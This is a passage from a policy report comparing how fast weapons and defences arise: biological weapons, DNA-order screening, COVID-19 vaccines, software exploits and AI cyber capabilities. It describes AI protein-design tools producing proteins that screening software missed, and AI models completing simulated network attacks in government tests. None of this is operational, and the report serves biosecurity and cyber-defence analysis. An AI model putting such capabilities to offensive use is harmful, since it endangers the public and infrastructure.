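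Defenders have no such lead against a new germ. COVID-19 is the best-documented test of how fast they can respond, although it was not a weapon. Researchers settled the design of a vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome. Testing and approving the first vaccines took almost eleven months, and giving half the world's population a first dose took about eleven more.

### From germ theory to state programmes

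People used disease in war long before they understood it. In 1763 the British garrison at Fort Pitt in Pennsylvania gave Delaware envoys blankets from a smallpox hospital. But nobody could grow a chosen germ until the 1870s and 1880s, when Koch and others identified the bacteria that cause anthrax, tuberculosis, cholera and glanders, a disease of horses. This report counts the years from Koch's 1876 paper on anthrax.

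Bacteriologists mostly saw Koch's finding as a way to prevent disease. Most did not think of a weapon, just as most specialists had not when chlorine was discovered. The idea of misuse was in print by 1894, when H. G. Wells published a short story about an anarchist who steals what he takes to be cholera bacteria.

In 1915 Anton Dilger, an American-born doctor working for Germany, grew anthrax and glanders bacteria in a house near Washington. Paid helpers used them on horses and mules waiting to be shipped to the Allies, and German agents made similar attempts in Europe and Argentina. Nobody knows how many animals these attacks killed, so 1915 is the date of first use, but the weapon may not have worked. A stricter date is October 1940, when the Japanese army started a plague outbreak that killed about a hundred people in the Chinese city of Ningbo. Using that date makes the uptake lag 64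 years instead of 39.

France and the Soviet Union began biological weapons programmes in the 1920s. Japan followed in the 1930s, and its Unit 731 killed thousands of prisoners in experiments. Britain tested anthrax on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942 and kept the public off it until 1990. The United States started large-scale work in 1943.

Armies used biological weapons very little, given all this effort. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that the difficulty of biological research held these weapons back more than a shortage of materials did. For nuclear weapons, materials were the bigger obstacle. The few attacks by individuals and small groups fit her argument. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that later used sarin, first tried biological agents and apparently harmed nobody with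 them. The FBI concluded that a researcher in the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, though some scientists dispute the evidence. Researchers have begun laboratory trials to test whether AI makes biological research easier.

### The smallpox vaccine

Edward Jenner, an English doctor, introduced vaccination against smallpox in 1796. The Soviet Union prepared smallpox as a weapon during the Cold War, according to former officials of its programme. The defence gap is therefore negative, as the vaccine came more than 150 years before the weapon.

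Vaccination eradicated smallpox, as the World Health Organization (WHO) declared in 1980, and countries stopped vaccinating. In 2026 most people under 45 have never had the vaccine, so they are about as vulnerable to smallpox as people were before Jenner. After the anthrax letters, the United States bought enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. Defenders are therefore much better prepared for smallpox than for a new virus, because they know that the vaccine works and have doses in storage. They would still have to vaccinate people after an attack had begun.

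### Asilomar, 1975

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University reported the first DNA molecule made by joining DNA from two viruses. The next year Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to copy spliced DNA inside bacteria. Some biologists worried that a harmless laboratory bacterium might pick up a dangerous gene and escape. In July 1974, less than two years after the 1972 paper, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks.

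As far as anyone knows, laboratories observed the pause. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged riskier, while keeping a few experiments off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned this scheme into guidelines in 1976. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how they set containment requirements and called for research institutions to have their own biosafety committees.

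Berg had an easier case to make than Leo Szilard had in 1939, when Szilard failed to persuade other physicists to keep fission results secret. Berg asked scientists only to delay experiments that might have infected their own staff. His field was small, and most of its members depended on funders who could enforce what was agreed. The organisers also made agreement easier by leaving biological weapons off the agenda. The hazards turned out to be smaller than people had feared, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years, so nobody found out how long scientists would have obeyed a rule that kept them from important work.

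The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money. Companies could follow them or not.

American policy has since returned to the idea of putting some experiments off limits. In July 2026 the government issued new rules on high-risk life-science research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, on one of the rules' principles, "that there are categories of research too risky to pursue". He gave the example of dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities.

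### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol, in force from 1928, banned the use of biological as well as chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention banned developing, making and storing biological weapons. Governments began signing it in April 1972, and it came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Counted from 1915, the control gap is 13 years for the ban on use and 60 years for the ban on possession.

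The Convention was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons. Diplomats agreed on it quickly, partly because they left out inspections. The Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, and many officials thought such weapons had little military value. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

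The Soviet leadership set up a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat in the early 1970s, at about the time the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, and used it to expand the weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit the cause until 1992. Western governments had suspected a large programme but learned its true size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

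Inspectors might have missed much of this anyway. A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, and neither needs a rare material like enriched uranium. The United States used this argument in 2001 when it rejected a draft inspection agreement after six years of talks. As of 2026, the Convention still has no inspectorate.

The Convention may well have discouraged governments that were only mildly interested in biological weapons, though nobody can count programmes that never started. It did not stop a government that wanted the weapons and could hide them. The scientists at Asilomar, by contrast, wanted their rule to work because they would have been among the first victims of an accident. That difference in motive probably mattered more than how early or late each rule came.

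### How long the COVID-19 vaccines took

Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. The first vaccines to finish large trials used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. These vaccines give cells the instructions for the spike, a protein on the virus's surface, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Designers mainly need to change the instructions to target a new virus, so they could start from the genome without waiting for a sample.

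| Step | Date | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna and the NIH settle their vaccine's sequence | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| First volunteer receives it | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
| Trials with tens of thousands of people begin | 27 July 2020 | 198 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech announce first large-trial results | 9 November 2020 | 303 |
| Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 2 December 2020 | 326 |
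| Half the world's population has had a dose | around November 2021 | about 660 |
| Two thirds have had a dose | mid-2022 | about 900 |

Russia and China approved their own Covid-19 vaccines in the summer of 2020, before the large trials had finished. The table uses a stricter standard and excludes these approvals.

Design took less than 1 per cent of the 326 days. Making a first batch, testing it for purity and preparing the trial took most of the next nine weeks. The trials and their review then took 261 days, four-fifths of the total.

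A vaccine trial takes time because researchers must wait for people to fall ill. Pfizer and BioNTech gave half of some 43,000 volunteers the vaccine and the other half a dummy injection. When 170 volunteers had caught COVID-19, 162 of them had received the dummy injection and 8 the vaccine. Since the groups were about the same size, the vaccine had prevented 95 per cent of cases (1 − 8/162). The companies reached 170 cases quickly because the virus was spreading fast. With a tenth as many infections, the same trial would have needed roughly ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long. Researchers also saved time by overlapping stages normally run one after another.

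Making and delivering the Covid-19 vaccines took longer than all the earlier steps. Governments had paid companies to build production lines before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so some doses were ready on the day of approval, but far too few. By the end of 2021 health workers had given about nine billion doses, yet fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received one. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply. India, which was supposed to make many of the doses for poorer countries, held back exports for much of 2021 while it fought its own epidemic.

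Britain and Israel were using Covid-19 vaccines on a large scale by early 2021, about a year after the virus's genome was published. The world as a whole reached that point by late 2021, and the poorest countries reached it later.

### The decades before January 2020

The two days of design depended on about thirty years of earlier research. In 1990 a team in Wisconsin injected mRNA into mice and found that their muscles made the protein it encoded. But the body treats foreign mRNA as a sign of infection, and most early attempts to use it failed because of the resulting inflammation. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania reported in 2005 that altering one of the molecule's building blocks prevented much of this inflammation. Others spent years developing the tiny fat droplets that carry mRNA into cells.

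COVID-19 vaccines also drew on earlier research. Outbreaks of two related diseases, SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012, had led scientists to study the coronavirus spike protein. The protein changes shape easily, and an immune system trained on the wrong shape protects less well. By 2017, researchers working on MERS had found a small change that held the protein in the right shape, and the designers of several COVID-19 vaccines made the same change.

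The uptake lag for mRNA vaccines is 15 years if counted from 2005, close to the 17 years medical researchers often quote. The pandemic shortened only the last part of that process. Vaccine designers would have less earlier work to copy for a virus from a less familiar family, and some viruses resist vaccines. Scientists identified HIV, for example, in 1983 and still had no vaccine against it in 2026.

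### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 governments backed a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of recognising the next pandemic threat. If developers again took 65 days to give the first volunteer a dose, they would have 35 days left for trials and review, which took 261 days in 2020. The plan therefore depends on doing much of the work in advance, by testing vaccines against whole families of viruses and agreeing with regulators on what evidence they will accept. A vaccine that met the target would still have to be made and delivered in billions of doses.

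The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) judges the target "not yet achievable in many areas". Funding for research on tests, treatments and vaccines fell again in the 2024 financial year. In 2025 the United States closed Project NextGen, which was developing better COVID-19 vaccines, and a network of centres looking for antiviral drugs. Britain, Germany and France also cut their spending on international health and research. Treatments lost the most funding. Few candidate drugs have moved beyond the early stages of development, and companies have dropped several as outbreaks faded.

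WHO members made some progress by adopting a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but they were still negotiating an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the benefits that come from them. Vaccine research on mpox, Marburg and Nipah viruses advanced, and African countries expanded their capacity to make vaccines. The Secretariat also expects AI to speed up the design of vaccines and drugs, but this would help least with trials, manufacturing and distribution, which caused the longest delays during COVID-19. The Secretariat will close in March 2027, and in early 2026 nobody had decided who would track the target after that.

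### Screening DNA orders

Vaccines work only after someone has released a germ, whereas screening DNA orders is meant to stop people from obtaining the material to make one. Biologists routinely send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. A company that screens compares each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is.

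In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook in New York State showed that they could make live poliovirus from its published sequence, without a sample of the virus. Epstein and colleagues note that this did not surprise specialists, because others had shown in 1981 that DNA copies of the virus's genome were infectious. But it changed the policy debate, because locking up samples would no longer be enough to keep people from obtaining a virus. At least one company, Blue Heron, was already screening its DNA orders. In June 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London.

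That December an advisory board recommended that the US government set common screening standards and fund only scientists who bought from companies that met them. The government instead issued voluntary guidance in 2010. By then the industry had written its own rules, after what the journal *Nature* called a "standards war". Two large manufacturers had proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check against a fixed list, but withdrew it when critics objected that it would catch less than the methods many firms already used.

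### AI-designed proteins and a ten-month repair

In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI protein-design tools could rewrite a harmful protein so that screening software would not recognise it. They found that the software often missed the rewritten proteins. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported the weakness and the repair. The tests ran on computers and did not show that the altered proteins would still do harm.

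The researchers kept the weakness secret until a fix was in place, as security specialists do with a newly found software flaw. According to Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project*, four DNA synthesis companies helped test the screening tools and develop patches. The confidential work took ten months. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says companies around the world have adopted the patches.

The patches greatly improved detection of the altered proteins most likely to keep working, but the software may still miss some. Horvitz expects more weaknesses to appear, including in areas other than proteins (Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*). *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* argues that screening may prevent most people from obtaining pandemic agents for many years, but that progress in protein design will gradually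 undermine it.

Publication took longer than the repair. *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague for others to reproduce, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers then divided their data and code into tiers by potential danger. Scientists who want the sensitive parts apply to a non-profit group, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, whose experts review each request. The paper appeared in October 2025, about two years after the project began. Microsoft believes it was the first time a leading journal had formally accepted such an arrangement. It is a workable compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing, although it relies on a small committee to judge who is trustworthy.

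The defenders found this weakness themselves, and nobody has reported an attack that used it. They could also fix it by updating software at a limited number of companies, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people.

### Screening rules up to 2026

The legal rules took longer than the patches. In April 2024 the US government made screening a condition of research funding, more than 17 years after its advisory board suggested it. A year later a new administration ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will not take full effect until October 2027.

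The new U.S. policy on DNA screening is stricter than the old one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life-science funding must buy DNA from certified suppliers, and that a government standards agency will test the suppliers' screening software. Laboratory machines that print DNA must block any job that approved software has not cleared. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

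Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, the screening policy still doesn't cover private laboratories and companies that take no federal money, so they can buy from suppliers that do not screen. A later president could also withdraw it, as happened to the previous policy. Bills in both houses of Congress would go further, and in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in asking for a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Industries rarely ask to be regulated, but DNA manufacturers that pay for screening lose business to those that don't.

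Other countries are at a similar stage. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a binding law in December 2025, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the law to be adopted in 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled over an unrelated dispute about genetically modified organisms. China has no national rule, although some of its largest manufacturers have joined the industry's screening consortium.

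Mehta and Hopkins argue that American law alone could affect about half of the world's orders. Buyers in the United States account for 30 to 40 per cent of purchases, and foreign companies would have to screen to sell to them. Their estimate is for a law that covers every buyer. The policy of November 2026 covers only buyers with federal grants, so it will affect fewer orders.

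## Software flaws: exploits, patches and AI

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began spreading between Windows computers, encrypting their files and demanding payment to unlock them. Fifty-nine days earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw WannaCry used, but hundreds of thousands of computers did not have it.

Software exploits have left more cases to measure than any other kind of weapon. Researchers have timed hundreds of attacks, and one security company has collected more than a billion records of organisations fixing known flaws. In 2026 there was also an early test of whether defenders gain time by getting a powerful AI model before attackers do.

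### From flaw to installed patch

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner would not allow. An exploit is a working method of using the mistake. People who find a vulnerability may keep it secret, sell it or disclose it, usually to the program's vendor first and to the public later. The vendor then writes a patch to correct the mistake, and owners install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch exists, which gives the vendor zero days to prepare.

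These steps fit the intervals used for physical weapons. Discovery dates from the day someone finds the vulnerability, and the weapon from the day an exploit first works. The countermeasure dates from when most affected machines have the patch, because a patch doesn't protect a machine until the owner installs it.

American federal law has banned breaking into computers since the 1980s and British law since 1990, so the control gap for any recent exploit is negative. Like the ban on poison gas, these laws have not stopped attackers, many of whom work for governments or live in countries that protect them.

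Publishing a flaw helps both attackers and defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain that defenders often gain more when the flaw is in software. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it. Attackers might well have found the flaw even if it had not been published. Door locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

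### How long exploits stay secret

The best evidence on secret exploits is old. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, published *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016. Ablon noted that there was little public research because people who hold such exploits rarely share their records. RAND obtained its data from a private group of exploit developers.

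Half of the exploits took 22 days or less to write, according to Federal Times (2017). The vulnerabilities then stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* reports that a quarter stayed secret for less than 18 months and a quarter for more than nine and a half years. The Intercept (2017) reports that severe flaws, and flaws in widely used programs, did not become public any sooner than others. The uptake lag was therefore about three weeks, and the defence gap was about seven years before anyone could start installing a patch.

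The figures come from one group, which chose flaws it expected to be useful. About 40 per cent were still secret when the study ended, so RAND had to estimate how long they would last. A later RAND study found that flaws in computer infrastructure lasted about three years on average, longer than those in other kinds of software. That study used publicly catalogued flaws, so it left out those that nobody had reported yet.

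RAND also estimated that outsiders would find and disclose only about 6 per cent of the flaws in a secret stockpile in a year. Two groups searching the same program in the 2000s rarely found the same flaw.

### From patch to attack

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, tracks flaws that attackers are known to have used and measures the average time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation. This is often called the time from disclosure to exploitation, although a flaw can become public before its patch is released.

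| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The values up to 2023 appear in SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*, and the last two in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A value of −7 means exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out.

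The 70-day fall in the average does not necessarily mean that attackers became faster, because the average combines two kinds of attack. Exploitation of a zero-day starts before the patch and counts as a negative number, while exploitation of a flaw that already has a patch counts as a positive one. If zero-days make up a larger share of attacks, the average falls even if no attacker works faster.

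Suppose attackers exploit zero-days 20 days before the patch and other flaws 60 days after it. If 62 per cent of the flaws are zero-days, the average time from patch to exploit is 0.62 × (−20) + 0.38 × 60, or about 10 days. At 70 per cent it is 4 days, and at 84 per cent it is about −7 days.

Zero-days made up 62 per cent of Mandiant's cases in 2021 and 2022 and 70 per cent (97 of 138) in 2023, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The average time to exploitation fell by 27 days between those periods. The rise of eight percentage points could explain the whole fall only if attacks on patched flaws came about 11 months later, on average, than attacks on zero-days. If they came four months later, the rise would explain about ten of the 27 days.

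Attackers became much faster at exploiting patched flaws, although the sample is small. Of 41 such flaws exploited in 2023, attackers used 12 per cent within a day of the patch, 29 per cent within a week and 56 per cent within a month, according to CPO Magazine. Only two took longer than six months, compared with at least a quarter in earlier years.

The fall since 2023 is harder to explain. Google counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) describe the numbers as stabilising. Zero-days could still have become a larger share of all exploited flaws, since that share also depends on how many patched flaws Mandiant saw attackers use. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives better detection as one possible reason for the growing share. The average would also fall if investigators traced attacks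 further back, even if attackers behaved the same way.

The choice of average also matters. The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from Rapid7, another security company, measures how long new flaws take to enter a US government catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5, while the mean, which a few slow cases pull far above the typical case, fell from 61 days to 28.5. None of these figures describes an ordinary flaw, because attackers used fewer than 1% of the flaws disclosed in 2025, by Rapid7's count.

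### How long owners take to install a patch

The catalogue Rapid7 used belongs to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The flaws it lists are the most urgent to patch, because attackers are already using them.

Verizon, the American telecommunications company, publishes a yearly report on data breaches. The 2026 edition covers some 13,000 organisations, which had completely fixed only 26 per cent of the catalogued flaws, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the median time to a complete fix as 43 days, up from 32. For the first time in the report's 19 years, exploiting flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a victim's network. The breaches happened between November 2024 and October 2025, before the surge in the use of AI to search for flaws.

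Qualys, a security company that supplied data for the report, gives a shorter time. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) says the median time from detecting one of these flaws to closing it held steady at nine days. The two medians probably differ because Qualys counts each flaw on each machine, while Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when an organisation has dealt with it everywhere. The last few machines take much longer to fix than the first.

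Abbasi attributes the worse results to volume. The number of cases to fix, counting every machine, grew from 69 million to 527 million in four years, though some of that growth may simply reflect Qualys monitoring more machines. Owners fixed more than ever in 2025, but 35 per cent of cases were still open after 28 days, up from 27 per cent the year before, and about 9 per cent seemed unlikely ever to be fixed. Qualys sells automated patching and concludes that customers need more automation, but its conclusion fits the data.

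An earlier Verizon report found a similar problem. According to Telecompetitor, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of their critical vulnerabilities once patches were available, while mass attacks appeared after a median of five days. If owners need six or seven weeks to patch and attackers need less than a month to attack, the typical owner finishes patching after the attacks have begun.

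Many organisations don't aim to patch faster. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They think this may have been a reasonable risk, because skilled attackers were scarce and most firms were not worth their time.

### WannaCry, March to June 2017

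WannaCry exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already found the flaw and written an exploit for it called EternalBlue. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained the exploit, and the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft.

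| Event | Date | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft releases the patch | 14 March 2017 | 0 |
| The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 14 April 2017 | 31 |
| WannaCry spreads | 12 May 2017 | 59 |
| NotPetya spreads with the same exploit | 27 June 2017 | 105 |

WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone opening a file. It reached about 150 countries, and the American and British governments later blamed North Korea for it. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped most of the spread within hours when he registered a web address that the worm checked before running.

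The National Audit Office later found that the attack had disrupted about a third of National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. On 17 March and again on 28 April, the NHS's digital agency had told hospitals to install the patch. The health department had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed its advice.

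Some delays had practical causes. A hospital has to test an update before relying on it for patient care, and some scanners ran old versions of Windows that only the manufacturer could change. Microsoft had also stopped issuing free patches for Windows XP, and released one only after the outbreak began. But most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available since March.

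The defence gap depends heavily on which weapon and which defence one counts. The patch came more than five years after the NSA's exploit but 59 days before WannaCry, which makes the gap for WannaCry −59 days. If a defence counts only once it is fielded at scale, the gap was still open on 27 June, when NotPetya infected unpatched machines 46 days after WannaCry made world news. NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, so the patch alone would not have contained it.

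### What AI models can do in cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, based on how long the tasks take human experts. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small test systems. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and had experts estimate times for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, that length was 16 minutes.

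AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length was doubling every eight months according to AISI's November 2025 estimate, and every 4.7 months according to its February 2026 estimate. It would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a new trend.

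Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar rate. Working with ten security professionals, it estimated that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The AISI test has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the test cannot show how much longer a task the model could handle. AISI also caps the amount of text a model may process, which keeps results comparable but understates what the models can do.

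AISI also has a harder test, in which models attack simulated company networks, starting from inside. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated attack, in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending these networks, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models could attack a well-guarded company.

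Evidence from real attacks has been slower to appear. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found more evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in their operations. But in *M-Trends 2026*, which draws on Mandiant's investigations, Kutscher (2026) does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

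### Giving defenders the model first

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that build or run important software, instead of releasing it to the public. The programme, Project Glasswing, had about 50 partners by late May. Anthropic said then that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Fighter Command had wanted a similar head start before the RAF used Window. Like replacing encryption before anyone builds a large quantum computer, the project is an attempt to make the defence gap negative.

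Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Cloudflare, the network company, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model.

Anthropic also ran the model, Mythos Preview, on more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers and whose code anyone can read. It reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as serious. People, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

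Checking and fixing the flaws was slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain these projects, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only bugs already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Companies working on their own code moved faster, using another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

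Some security specialists distrust these numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) calls the launch a public-relations success, complains that almost none of the flaws have patches, and says something about the data looks "fishy". VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, noticed that Anthropic claimed 88 published security advisories, but Anthropic's public list showed only 27 fixed flaws and had not grown in almost three weeks.

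Schneier also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. AISI's results do not settle this, because they measure attacks on networks, and the difference between six successes in ten and three in ten could be due to chance. But they suggest that another company had a comparable model at about the same time. If so, restricting one model gave defenders less time than the publicity implied.

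### Flaws found, patched and installed

Anthropic keeps a public count of the open-source flaws it has reported to maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
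| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In May, Anthropic said the share of patched flaws was low partly because vendors had had little time. The software industry usually gives them 90 days before making a flaw public, and most of that period had yet to pass. By November, this no longer explained why older flaws were unpatched. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

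The situation is probably somewhat better than the counts indicate. Maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic can miss those patches. The counts also include minor flaws, which busy volunteers may sensibly leave for later. When maintainers ask, Anthropic sends some reports unchecked, and some of those may not describe real flaws. Even so, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day between May and November, while known patches averaged about three a day.

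According to Murphy and Stone, the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, attackers tend to gain at first and defenders later, because a program has a finite number of flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds the same share of them at random. If each side finds 10, the attackers will know of about nine that the defenders haven't found and so can't patch. That number rises to about 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to about nine if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100.

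But this assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they patched only 12 per cent of the flaws they found, attackers would have about 47 usable flaws when each side had found 50, and 88 when each had found them all. The more both sides searched, the more usable flaws attackers would have. Real programs also change constantly and gain new flaws, which makes the defenders' task harder than in the model.

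Early access therefore probably shortened the defence gap for some software. Mozilla found the Firefox flaws itself and fixed them, and most copies of the browser update automatically. The gap probably also shortened for cloud companies that run their own code on their own machines. The open-source projects show little sign of a shorter gap so far, because most of the reported flaws have no known patch.

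Anthropic's counts also do not show how many owners installed the patches, and Verizon's latest figures cover the period before Glasswing began. A new patch can temporarily put owners who are slow to install it in more danger, because attackers can study its changes to find the flaw. Murphy and Stone expect AI to speed up this work and make attacks cheap enough to use against firms that were once not worth attacking. AI may also help defenders write and test patches. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) reviewed nine arguments that AI will favour attackers and nine that it will favour defenders, and found no single answer.

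The value of a head start also depends on how long it lasts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the leading models in cyber skills, and that the gap had since narrowed. Organisations that needed 43 days to install an urgent patch in 2025 could install one within six months, provided the patch existed. But at the pace of May to November 2026, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 open reports, even if Anthropic sent them no more.

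## Average lags, and the bias in the famous cases

Chlorine became a weapon 141 years after its discovery, the atomic bomb took 6.6 years, and a typical software exploit takes about three weeks. Studies of more ordinary research, both military and civilian, put the usual lag from a scientific finding to a working product at roughly 9 to 25 years. Much of that range comes from differences in how far back each study went.

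The famous weapons are also a biased sample. People remember them because they worked, and tend to forget both failed ideas and bans on weapons that nobody went on to use.

### Project Hindsight

Between 1945 and 1963 the American armed services spent about $10 billion on science and technology, and the Defense Department wanted to know what it had got for the money. *Project Hindsight* (1969), a study by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, used teams of scientists and engineers to examine 20 recent systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, two sea mines and a transport aircraft. The teams compared each system with older equipment that did roughly the same job, then traced the improvements back to the people who had thought of them. They documented 710 "events", each a new idea and the work that tested it.

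Basic research aimed at a particular problem took a median of nine years to reach the design of a weapon. Some research that scientists had done simply to extend knowledge took 20 years or more. Research made up only 9 per cent of the events that the study could classify, and development and engineering made up the rest. The teams found just two cases in which recent science had suggested a fundamentally different way of doing something: the transistor and its relatives, and a type of heat-activated battery.

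Engineers also made many of the advances after they had begun developing the weapon. This was true of 41 per cent of the events for the Lance missile and 60 per cent for Minuteman II. The Lance programme had begun with assurances that the necessary knowledge was already available. An uptake lag can therefore include time spent making further advances that the weapon needs. The builders of the atomic bomb, for example, had to identify plutonium and purify graphite while they were developing it.

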